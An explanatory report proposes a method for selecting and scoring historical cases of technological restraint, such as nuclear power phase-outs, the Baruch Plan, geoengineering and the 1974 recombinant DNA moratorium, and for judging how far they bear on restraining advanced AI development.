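# How to rate historical cases of technological restraint and judge whether they apply to advanced AI

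## What it means to rate a case of technological restraint

Technological restraint is a deliberate decision not to research, develop, deploy or use a technology that an actor could have pursued. States have made such decisions about weapons, aircraft and computer networks, and some researchers now collect these cases to help judge whether anyone could slow or stop the development of advanced AI if it looked too dangerous. Rating a case means scoring how strong the restraint was and how far its causes are also present for AI, because a past case helps answer that question only after someone has judged both.

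The question predates the present AI industry. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that nobody could build a workable defense against the most dangerous new technologies, so the only realistic choice was to limit their development, which he called relinquishment (Matthijs Maas, *Paths Untaken*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). Many people have found relinquishment implausible, either because they think useful technologies always spread or because they expect military and commercial rivals to overtake whoever stops first.

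*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks whether major governments could still restrict frontier AI development if they came to believe that continuing it posed unacceptable risks. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers mainly by looking at AI itself. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so governments could in principle find the hardware and monitor it. This becomes harder, and perhaps impossible, as chips spread and training gets cheaper. The record of other technologies is useful for a separate question, which is whether governments able to restrict AI would actually do so while rivals were working on it and something valuable was within reach.

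### The basic terms

The historical examples here are Maas's.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | A deliberate decision not to research, develop, deploy or use a technology that the actor could have pursued | Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton nuclear weapon stayed on the drawing board |
| Delay | A technology arrives later than it could have, whether or not anyone intended this | Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733 |
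| Abandonment | Restraint that begins after work has started | In the early 1990s DARPA, a US military research agency, ended its programme to develop "machines that think" |
| Advanced AI | AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI) | A single system that could replace a lawyer, a chemist and a programmer |
| Unilateral restraint | One actor holds back alone | The United States gave up Project Westford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communications |
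| Collective restraint | Several actors hold back together, through agreement, law or enforcement | Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era |

Restraint and delay need separate names because either can occur without the other. Maas suggests that the flying shuttle came late because nobody had noticed the opportunity. If so, there was a very long delay even though nobody was holding back. Restraint also causes no delay if one laboratory stops work and a rival finishes on the date the first would have.

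Maas defines restraint more narrowly, as a decision to withhold "indefinitely" from developing or at least deploying a technology. This excludes a two-year pause, whereas the wider definition includes it and lets the rater give it a lower rating for being short. The wider definition seems better because a realistic proposal for AI might well be for a pause of a few years.

Maas's later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, lists a dozen overlapping names for advanced AI, from "strong AI" to "superintelligence". His *Components of strategic clarity* defines "transformative AI" by its effects on society, such as disruption comparable to the industrial revolution. A definition based on ability suits this report better, because people can confirm a system's effects only once it is in use, when it is too late to withhold it.

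Whether restraint counts as unilateral depends on whose decision is in question. A national law that slows every AI company in a country produces collective restraint among the companies. If no other country follows, the same law is unilateral restraint by the state. Maas also describes "externally imposed" restraint, which counts as collective here because enforcement is one way several actors come to hold back together.

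In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, makes much the same distinction between individual and collective restraint. An actor holding back alone can "burn a lead", which means spending its head start on safety work, but this gives it only as much time as it is ahead. It can also drop out of the race, but those who stay in will continue to pose the danger. These limits lead Carlsmith to consider collective restraint, where he is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation and regards the international case as the hardest. Barnett similarly argues that a country that slows alone risks falling behind, so sustained restraint of almost any kind requires countries to verify each other's conduct.

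The difficulty of international restraint depends partly on what each side expects the other to do. In Carlsmith's simple model of two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you do better to rush too, because 50% is lower than 60% and you also prefer a world order of your own. If the rival is waiting, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and a lead may well not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better to rush whatever the other does.

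The numbers are only illustrative, and Carlsmith points out that a player who does not believe in the danger will rush regardless. But if the model is even roughly right, misjudging the historical record in either direction is dangerous. A belief that restraint never works is partly self-fulfilling, while an inflated view of the record can lead a country to trust its rival wrongly, wait, and end up with the 60%.

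### Why one overall rating misleads

Giving each case a single mark for how encouraging it is would combine two things that can vary independently, although it would be simpler.

Maas says the nuclear-powered aircraft was abandoned because of its cost and worries about risk. The restraint was thorough, and no air force flies one today. But a nuclear aircraft earns nothing until it works. Maas says a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way seems to have helped past unilateral restraint, and that such features appear absent or weaker in AI. AI companies sell what they have at each stage and can put the money into the next, so the aircraft is rather weak evidence about whether AI development can be restrained.

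The Baruch Plan scores close to zero as restraint, but its circumstances look a good deal like the ones many people fear for AI. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control; the Soviet Union objected, and the plan was never adopted. The technology was new and had great military value, and the state in the lead faced a rival that distrusted it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares the two technologies, finds that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the failure. Boudreaux and colleagues, for instance, argue that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. The review also cites a more hopeful reading by Zaidi and Dafoe, who describe the years just after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race.

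As a rough illustration, the aircraft might get 9 out of 10 for strength and 1 for transferability (how far its causes carry over), and the Baruch Plan 1 and 9. Both average 5, and so does a middling case with 5 on each count. Multiplying the marks separates the middling case, which gets 25 against 9 for each of the others, but the aircraft and the Baruch Plan still tie. The aircraft is a success of doubtful relevance and the Baruch Plan is a relevant failure, so anyone designing an AI treaty would want to tell them apart. A single mark also hides disagreement, because two raters can both give a 5 while disagreeing about everything that led to it.

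Another reason to rate transferability separately from strength is that it depends on the kind of AI restraint one has in mind, while the strength of a past case is fixed. The United States could drop Project Westford by its own decision, so the case has some bearing on whether a government might cancel an AI project that it runs itself. It has much less bearing on whether the United States and China could agree to limit training and verify each other's compliance. A transferability score therefore means little unless it is tied to a specific form of AI restraint, and the same case needs a separate score for each form.

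### Maas's longlist

The division into strength and transferability comes from Maas. In a comment on an April 2022 LessWrong forum post, he wrote that he was surveying historical cases of restraint and delay with a research group at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, to draw lessons for AGI strategy. He linked to a longlist of candidate cases and said it included a "[subjective] assessment" (the brackets are his) of the strength of the restraint and its transferability to AGI. In a later comment, he said the list had about 160 candidates, and warned that many needed much further analysis. He added that the project aimed to survey cases of delay, restraint and abandonment after development, and to work out the reasons behind them. Others, including the research group AI Impacts, have studied similar material.

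These comments name the two ratings but don't give the points of a scale or a rule for assigning them, and the 2022 essay does not mention the ratings. In June 2023, the notes to a podcast interview, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Can we pause AI Development?*, still described the list as an "incomplete longlist database". The literature review has one entry on the topic, which covers causes such as regulation, public opposition and historical accident but contains no scores. Maas divides the problem sensibly and labels his judgements candidly, but ratings that somebody else could repeat need more, starting with a written definition of every point on the scale.

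His main claim does not depend on the scores. In the Verfassungsblog essay, he argues that the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than rational self-interest would predict and better than people at the time often expected. By his count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. He thinks people underestimate how common such outcomes are because failures of arms control are memorable and few people hear about weapons that were never built. When people do notice an unbuilt weapon, they tend to assume the technology would never have worked.

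From this Maas concludes that people should be slightly less pessimistic than they usually are about restraining future technologies. The evidence supports about that much. A list compiled by looking for restraint can refute the claim that restraint never happens, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the occasions on which actors went ahead. Maas also grants that in some of his cases the actors seem to have stopped because they thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Those cases are weaker evidence that a technology that works can be restrained.

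### Feasible is not the same as desirable

In the abstract of his 2023 talk, Chalmers' *AI Ethics with Matthijs Maas* (2023), Maas says that the historical record of technological restraint does not make restraint for AI desirable at present, or an easy, wise or competitive strategy. In the comments on his *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, he calls "Containing", or ensuring that AGI comes late or never, relatively underexplored, but says he is not yet convinced that it deserves to be a major pillar for direct action. He would switch to it if the chance of making AI systems safe looked extremely low.

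Feasibility concerns whether actors could hold back and keep holding back. Desirability concerns whether they should, which rests on quite different arguments. Carlsmith, for example, points out that even a perfectly run pause postpones whatever good safe AI would do. About 0.75% of living people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 percentage points, counting civilisation as a whole, and 1 percentage point, counting only people now alive. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that for some years, though maybe not for decades.

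He contrasts this with an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people now alive and finds that a delay of a few years is about the longest that serves them. The two differ over how much future generations count, among other things, so they could agree on every score for every historical case and still disagree about whether to pause.

Whether restraint is feasible and whether it is desirable are related in two ways. If people will predictably evade a restraint regime, there is less reason to set one up. And fear of a technology is often among the causes of restraint, so the rater has to record what people believed about its dangers and how much that belief influenced the decision. The rating should not depend on whether the belief was correct, because a rater who considers that will tend to give high marks to the decisions he approves of.

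The task then has six steps. The scales they mention are a proposal, with no record of use behind them.

1. Choose the cases, by a rule that admits failures as well as successes.
2. Score the strength of the restraint, from 0 to 4 on each of five components: stage, coverage, duration, temptation and compliance.
3. Work out why the restraint held or failed.
4. Score transferability from 0 to 1, for a named form of AI restraint.
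5. Have other people score the same cases independently, and compare the results.
6. Draw a conclusion about feasibility that is no stronger than the scores allow.

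## Deciding which cases belong on the list

A list of cases to score needs stricter entry criteria than a list for gathering ideas. Maas was still collecting candidates, so he could reasonably include cases more freely in his longlist. But if a rater scores a technology that nobody could build, or that nobody turned down, the score has little to do with restraint. Four tests, which are a proposal like the scales, would keep most such cases out.

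1. The technology was feasible, or informed people at the time widely thought it was.
2. Some identifiable actor stood to gain from it.
3. Someone decided against it, or formally tried to get others to hold back.
4. A record of that decision or attempt survives.

The first test is needed because giving up something impossible takes no restraint. What decision-makers believed was possible matters as well as what was actually possible. A government that cancels a weapon it expects to work is showing restraint, even if engineers later find that the weapon would have failed. If the decision-makers had concluded that it would never work, the case should normally be left off the list.

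The second test requires a particular actor because "society" doesn't decide anything. The actor who decided need not be the one who stood to gain. For example, a drug company may want a trial that an ethics board refuses. That case qualifies, but the rater should note at once who wanted the trial and who stopped it. Raters later score temptation, which is the value that the deciding actor itself expected.

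The third test separates restraint from delay. The flying shuttle and early neural networks both fail it because nobody had to decide against them. In Maas's view, neural networks may have lost decades because money and hardware went to a rival approach. The mechanised sawmill is harder to classify. Maas writes that English investors avoided it for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it. Parliament had made no such decision, but an investor who turned down a sawmill for that reason had decided against it, so the case belongs on the list if there is evidence of such an investor. The Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms passes easily. The words about trying to get others to hold back keep failures such as the Baruch Plan on the list, which would otherwise contain only successes.

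The fourth test keeps raters from guessing at a motive. Meeting minutes, a law, a budget or an interview with someone who was present would each satisfy it. The test also excludes some real cases, which is a serious drawback.

### The electric car

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas says electric cars had an equal share of the US market in the 1900s, then declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel replied that batteries were a much more likely reason. He pointed out that their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, and thought the cultural explanation had too many steps and too weak an effect to explain the outcome.

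The fivefold rise shows how much room batteries had to improve. It is suggestive, but it comes from the wrong period to settle the argument. Settling it would require comparing how far electric and petrol cars of the same price could travel in 1910. The two explanations also overlap, since buyers may have thought of electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and needed no hand-cranking.

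The rater doesn't have to settle this, because the electric car fails the third test on either explanation. It passes the first test because people were driving it, and the second because its makers stood to gain. But buyers who preferred a petrol car, for whatever reason, were choosing one product over another, and neither Maas nor his critic mentions anyone who decided to hold electric cars back. The case is at most a delay, and Maas groups it with delays. The result would be different if a manufacturer's papers showed that the board had dropped an electric model it expected to sell well.

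### Where one case ends and the next begins

"Nuclear power" could be one case or more than a dozen, depending on whether the rater counts the technology or the countries that made decisions about it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a study of nuclear power by Jeffrey Heninger, sorts countries into four groups. France embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and gets about 70% of its electricity from it. The United States still runs reactors but has made new ones prohibitively expensive. Germany decided to phase out its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990, after a 1987 referendum. A single worldwide score for nuclear power would be inaccurate for both France and Italy because it would average their opposite decisions.

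If we count by country, Heninger's study yields twelve cases of a ban, phase-out or near-halt as of 2023, along with several countries that went ahead. Counting by decision yields more. In Germany, for example, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens chose a slow nuclear phase-out, and Angela Merkel's government reversed it and later adopted its own. But the extra cases are not independent. Merkel's phase-out and a second Italian referendum, in which 94% voted against new reactors, both followed Fukushima, so together they provide less evidence than two independent decisions would.

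Splitting a group also helps show which cases may not belong on the list. Regulators kept tightening the rules for American reactors, and those begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger is unsure whether anyone meant the stricter rules to stop construction. If nobody did, the American near-halt fails the third test.

The choice of unit can change whether restraint looks rare or common. In an invented example, actors held back three of ten technologies, and nuclear weapons are among the seven that went ahead, so the rate of restraint is 30%. If we instead count nuclear weapons by state programme, and there were 34 programmes of which states gave up 24, the same history contains 27 cases of restraint out of 43, or 63%. The figure of 34 is within Maas's range, though others count differently.

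A workable way to define a case is as one technology and one decider, or one group bound by a single agreement, from the decision until somebody reverses it. The rater can then combine cases to suit the question about AI. Someone asking whether a single country could halt AI by law should look at countries. For someone asking whether the whole world could refrain from building it, the 24 abandoned nuclear weapons programmes offer little evidence that it could, because other states built the bomb. Anyone who reports a rate should probably give it both by country and for the whole world.

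### AI Impacts' three cases

The nuclear study is part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which has a narrower test than the four above. An actor must have had reason to expect substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of concern about harms that would not directly affect that actor. The concern might be ethical, or about people with no means of redress, or about a risk the decision-maker does not believe in.

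The narrow test makes sense because an AI company that doubts the danger will stop only if somebody else's worry stops it. But a catastrophe caused by AI would presumably reach the people who built it, so cases in which the deciders feared for themselves are also informative, and the test excludes them. It also requires the researcher to settle the motive before admitting a case, and the motive is often the hardest thing to establish. For example, Maas says the United States refrained from Excalibur, a proposed space-based missile defence, and similar projects because of risks and treaty commitments. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the index to AI Impacts' project, puts Excalibur outside the main list, among other cases where somebody failed to pursue a gain, and AI Impacts had not investigated it. It seems better to include such cases and work out the motives afterwards.

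The project's researchers look for possible cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing. They then pick a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it. In October 2023, AI Impacts still described the guide containing those questions as forthcoming. Picking promising cases is a sensible way to learn how resistance works, but it is no better than Maas's longlist for learning how often resistance happens.

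Heninger completed three studies. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) covers solar geoengineering, a plan to cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Heninger estimates that this would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

For nuclear power, he estimates the benefits the United States forgoes. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If a fifth of that came from reactors instead of coal, and better regulation made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, the direct saving would be $16 billion a year. The switch would also avoid some $30 billion in climate damage and 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives but almost no money directly. Germany's figures are smaller but more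 reliable, because economists have studied the phase-out itself. Each year, closing half the reactors added about $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and some 1,100 deaths, against a gain of $0.2 billion from less waste and a lower risk of accidents.

The third study, AI Impacts (2023), covers vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the disease. Such a trial can take two months, while the main COVID-19 vaccine trials of 2020 took four, so Heninger assumes a saving of two months. He spreads an estimate of the pandemic's total toll on the United States evenly over 25 months, which makes two months equal to $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 deaths. To cover the world, he multiplies the money by four and the deaths by six. A second method, comparing deaths before and after the vaccines arrived, gives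 only 20,000 American lives saved. He also considers a saving of six months, if researchers had skipped the preparation and exposed volunteers directly to someone who was ill, but calls this very speculative.

An outside estimate has a similarly wide range. According to the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, one study found that challenge trials would have brought licensing forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. (These are years, so nobody should set them beside Heninger's deaths.)

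AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, written by a colleague of Heninger's, brings the studies together. Some of its figures differ from those in the project's index.

| Case | Value forgone, in the index | Value forgone, in the summary post | What a likely developer stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | $1–10 trillion a year | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
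| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Sometimes tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Part of the saving on electricity, up to $16 billion a year across the United States |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Billions or trillions of dollars and many thousands of lives | Perhaps billions in extra profit for Pfizer or Moderna |

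The top of the index's range for nuclear power is below Heninger's estimate for the United States alone. AI Impacts doesn't explain the range, but it would fit a country like Germany, so it may describe a typical country. For challenge trials, the summary's estimate is based on a saving of "more than a month", while Heninger's is based on two months. That explains only part of the gap, because by Heninger's method even one month would be worth well over a trillion dollars to the world.

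The last column matters most for a rater. The summary's author thinks the value at stake in the three cases was hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. But it is unclear who could have captured that value, so the author can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance.

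The doubt looks well founded when we consider each actor in turn. A coastal city threatened by the sea could build levees for the same money as geoengineering or less, and an oil company would have gained only marginally. Large countries had more to gain. Heninger puts their net gain at around $10 billion a year, although he also writes of "at least tens of billions". At $10 billion, a country that declined to geoengineer was giving up between a hundredth and a thousandth of what the world was losing. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also supports the doubt, reporting a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature.

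The difficulty is greater with challenge trials. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna would probably have made billions from launching two months earlier, while his colleague doubts it because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. Either way, ethics boards could block a trial, and they were barely tempted to allow one, since they would have shared none of the profit and little of the credit, and could expect the blame if a volunteer died.

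This does not rule out the cases. Governments subsidise solar panels and pay for research on obesity, which suggests that some of them count public benefits as their own gains. The challenge trials are also better evidence when broken into individual decisions. Heninger describes the boards' incentives rather than any particular refusal, and notes that dozens of challenge trials for other diseases have gone ahead. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, traces the three main efforts to run such studies during the pandemic, and it would be better to score each of those efforts than challenge trials as a whole.

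### Geoengineering since the failed experiments

Geoengineering has changed a lot since Heninger wrote about it in March 2023. Before 2006, a taboo limited the subject to one or two scientific papers a year. Then the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published a call for research, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. According to *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* in Physics Today, the subject still remained on the fringes of climate research for several years.

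Moving the research outdoors proved harder. SPICE, a British project, planned to test a way of delivering particles by spraying a little water from a kilometre-long hose attached to a tethered balloon. In September 2011 its public funder postponed the launch on the grounds that the project had not done enough to discuss its impacts with the public, and the balloon never flew. *Experiment Earth*, a book based on three years of sociological research among geoengineering scientists, follows the episode in detail. The Swedish Space Corporation likewise postponed SCoPEx, Harvard's stratospheric experiment, indefinitely in April 2021. Santa Clara University's *An ethical evaluation of stratospheric aerosol injection* attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmental groups and indigenous peoples.

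Each of these decisions has a date and a named decider, so they pass the third and fourth tests more clearly than "geoengineering" does. They are also much smaller decisions, because the researchers stood to gain knowledge and some prestige, while the trillions of dollars were a long way off.

Money for research has since grown. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, puts worldwide funding between 2007 and 2025 at around $340 million, half of it public. In 2025 alone, companies and philanthropists gave more than $60 million. ARIA, a research funder sponsored by the British government, has a £56.8 million programme that is to support five small outdoor experiments. It acknowledges in *Who decides?* (2026) that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use the technology. ARIA also pays for research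 on brightening clouds with sea salt, which is still indoors. Exame's *Cientistas estudam usar sal para 'clarear' nuvens e reduzir calor na Terra* (2026) gives 2028 as the earliest date for real-world tests.

Private companies have gone further. In April 2022 Make Sunsets, a Californian start-up, released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico, hoping they would burst and start to cool the planet, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. A strict rater might call that deployment on a tiny scale. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, has raised $75 million, which makes it the field's largest single recipient of funds, according to SRM360, an information service on the subject. It hopes to be able to deploy by the end of the decade, and *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that it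 wants governments as customers.

Stardust's outdoor work is less clear. In E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*, a co-founder described tests that would draw stratospheric air into a modified aircraft and release the particles inside it, so that none escaped. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* lists the status of the company's work as undisclosed, and adds that the company appears to have run outdoor experiments of some kind.

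Opponents can still stop a project. In May 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to halt a cloud-brightening test that it had learned about from the *New York Times*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* records that vote, but it also lists cloud-spraying over the Great Barrier Reef, funded mainly by the Australian government, as continuing in late 2025. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) contrasts the summit with a call to end public funding for solar geoengineering research, which hundreds of researchers had signed a few years earlier.

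A rater should now treat research and deployment as separate cases, because restraint on research has clearly weakened while governments are still refraining from deployment. The British government has publicly opposed deployment, which gives the rater a decision to score. AI Impacts' index has a single entry for both, running from 1974 or 2006 "to Present".

### Missing records and false positives

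Maas warns that his survey may undercount cases because it includes only what somebody has publicly documented. An official may have considered a technology and dropped it without leaving clear records. In other cases, nothing today would lead a historian to suspect that anyone had seriously considered the technology. The fourth test makes this undercount worse, but raters have to accept that if they want other people to be able to check their scores.

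Secrecy can also inflate the number of apparent cases of restraint. AI Impacts cites Soviet research on biological weapons as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people thought unethical. Someone compiling a list while that programme was still hidden might well have counted the Soviet Union as restrained.

The more common way to overcount is to include technologies that didn't work well. A bad idea and a good one that somebody gave up can both leave behind some plans, a cancellation and nothing in use today. The stated reasons may not separate the two, since an official who cancels a failing project might prefer to talk about safety. The rater can learn more from what engineers predicted before the decision and from whether anyone else with similar means went ahead. For example, France's reactors are good evidence that Italy gave up a technology that worked. Where no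 such comparison exists, the rater can mark the case as doubtful and report results with and without it.

There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Missing records remove decisions that people made quietly and early, while false positives add cases in which stopping was easy. A list can therefore omit real cases of restraint and still make restraint look easier than it is.

The best remedy is probably to start with a list made for another purpose, such as every proposal that reached a weapons agency in a given decade, or every country that could have afforded a reactor, and find out what happened to each entry. This is slow and misses ideas nobody wrote down. But it includes cases where actors went ahead, so the rater can work out a base rate (the share of comparable cases that ended in restraint). The rater should also keep the rejected candidates and note which test each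 one failed, so that anyone who thinks the electric car belongs on the list can dispute its rejection.

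## Scoring how strong the restraint was

The scale proposed here gives a restraint 0 to 4 points on each of the five components.

| Component | What the rater has to find out | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | What did the actors stop? | Nothing; at most they attached conditions to the work | Deployment: somebody built the technology, but nobody put it into service | Research |
| Coverage | What share of the capable actors agreed to hold back, or had to? | Almost none | About half | All or nearly all, including the leaders |
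| Duration | How long did the restraint last once the technology was feasible? | Less than 1 year | 5 to 15 years | 40 years or more |
| Temptation | What did the decider give up by not going ahead? | Little or nothing | A real gain, but one it could do without | Something it thought vital, such as a state's security or a company's survival |
| Compliance | How closely did conduct match the promise? | Most actors broke it | Most kept it, but there were several serious breaches | Conduct matched the promise, and independent evidence confirms this |

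Scores of 1 and 3 are for intermediate cases. For duration, 1 means one to five years and 3 means 15 to 40 years. For stage, a decision gets 1 if it stops only the use of a technology or only a small part of the research. It gets 3 if it stops development but not research.

Coverage and compliance are easy to confuse. For most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the US government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation. As Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, federally funded scientists seem to have respected the ban, with one possible exception. Private clinics, which the ban didn't bind, continued the research. The ban should therefore score high on compliance and low on coverage.

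The temptation score is relative to the decider's position, so a small laboratory and a superpower can both get a 4. Measuring temptation in dollars would make scientists' decisions look trivial next to those of governments.

### Why the five scores come before the total

It seems better to add the five scores than to multiply them, and to give no total when either stage or compliance is 0. Suppose every country agrees to ban research on a weapon it considers vital, the ban formally lasts fifty years, and every country secretly breaks it. The scores are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0, which add up to 16 out of 20 even though nobody held back. Multiplying them would correctly give 0, but it would also give 0 to every pause shorter than a year.

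Adding the scores also counts a point on any component the same, and the only justification is simplicity. Duration may not matter to someone planning a six-month pause but may matter more than almost anything else to someone planning a permanent ban. If the rater publishes all five scores, each planner can choose their own weights.

### Promises and conduct

A treaty's text shows what the parties promised, which helps in scoring stage and coverage, but it is not evidence that they complied. The Soviet Union, for example, continued its secret biological weapons programme after joining a treaty against such weapons.

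Scientists have broken written promises too. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. NIH eventually had outside researchers sign a memorandum before receiving the viruses. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former NIH director, reports that a number of those researchers did not comply with it.

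A laboratory can also follow the rules without having the required paperwork. In 1977 an environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for the genetic experiments of Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who had publicly called the dangers of such work imaginary. This led to press coverage and a Senate hearing. Yet Cook-Deegan reports that investigators interviewed the people in Thomas's laboratory and concluded that it had followed the rules throughout. A rater relying on documents alone would have scored Thomas too low and the recipients of Lewis's viruses too high.

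Inspections, laboratory notebooks, interviews with staff and court records are better evidence. If nobody has investigated, the rater should give a range, such as 1 to 4, and use that range when calculating the total.

### Restraint that is still in force

If a restraint is still in force, its final duration is unknown, so the rater can score the time so far and add a plus sign and a date. A ban that has lasted twenty years would get "3+, as of October 2026". This avoids treating the ban as permanent or as if it had just ended. To compare it with a restraint that has ended, the rater can ask, for example, whether each lasted at least ten years, and leave out ongoing restraints that are less than ten years old.

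Raters should count years of restraint only from when both the restraint and the technology exist. Germ-line gene therapy, which would change genes that people pass on to their children, shows how much difference this makes. When Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997, the NIH committee that reviews genetic research had refused for about ten years to consider proposals for it, and Germany had made it a crime. But for most of that time nobody could have done it safely. He dates the first concrete proposal for a treatment to 1995, so a rater in 1997 should have counted at most two years, for a score of 1+.

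Temptation can also grow during a restraint. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9 arrived, scientists published a new call for a ban on some of its uses, which *Trust in Science* compares with the events of the 1970s. A rater should rescore a continuing case after a change like the arrival of CRISPR–Cas9 and keep the old scores for comparison.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert it into bacteria, which then copied it. They mostly used *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that bacteria might escape from a laboratory carrying genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from a cancer virus.

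In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers of recombinant DNA. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, who formed a committee. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), a letter published in *Science* in July 1974, called on scientists worldwide to join the committee's members in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria, the committee asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully.

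The pause ended in February 1975, when about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. On the last morning, Fredrickson writes, an overwhelming majority backed the statement that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people voted against the organisers' overall plan, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had also signed the letter.

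The organisers' final report, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched types of experiment to four levels of containment. At the lowest level, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, while at the highest they would work behind air locks and shower before leaving. The organisers still wanted scientists to defer a few experiments, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

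An NIH committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules within a day. The agency issued full guidelines in June 1976 and eased them in January 1979, particularly for work with *E. coli*, after no such experiment had caused harm. These dates come from the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), written by two of the conference's organisers, reports that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then free of regulation and that pupils were doing some of them in good high schools.

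### Scoring the moratorium alone

Defined narrowly, the case covers the two deferred types of experiment from July 1974 to February 1975.

The case scores 4 for stage because the scientists stopped the research itself. A rater could arguably give almost any restraint a 4 here by defining the technology narrowly enough, and two types of experiment is a narrow definition. But a narrow definition usually lowers the case's temptation score, because the decider has less to give up.

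Coverage scores 3. Only eleven people signed the letter, all working in the United States, and nobody kept a list of who else accepted it. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised the Asilomar conference, while states made the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later. A rater can therefore look up the convention's parties. Some evidence suggests that the moratorium was widely accepted. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a memorandum pledging to stop his ongoing experiments of the first type. In Britain, the Medical Research Council set up a working party to decide how to respond. Others objected, including the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson, who complained that the statement was pompous, but Fredrickson doesn't mention anyone who announced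 that he would go ahead.

Duration: 0. The pause lasted seven months, and the technology was already feasible when it began.

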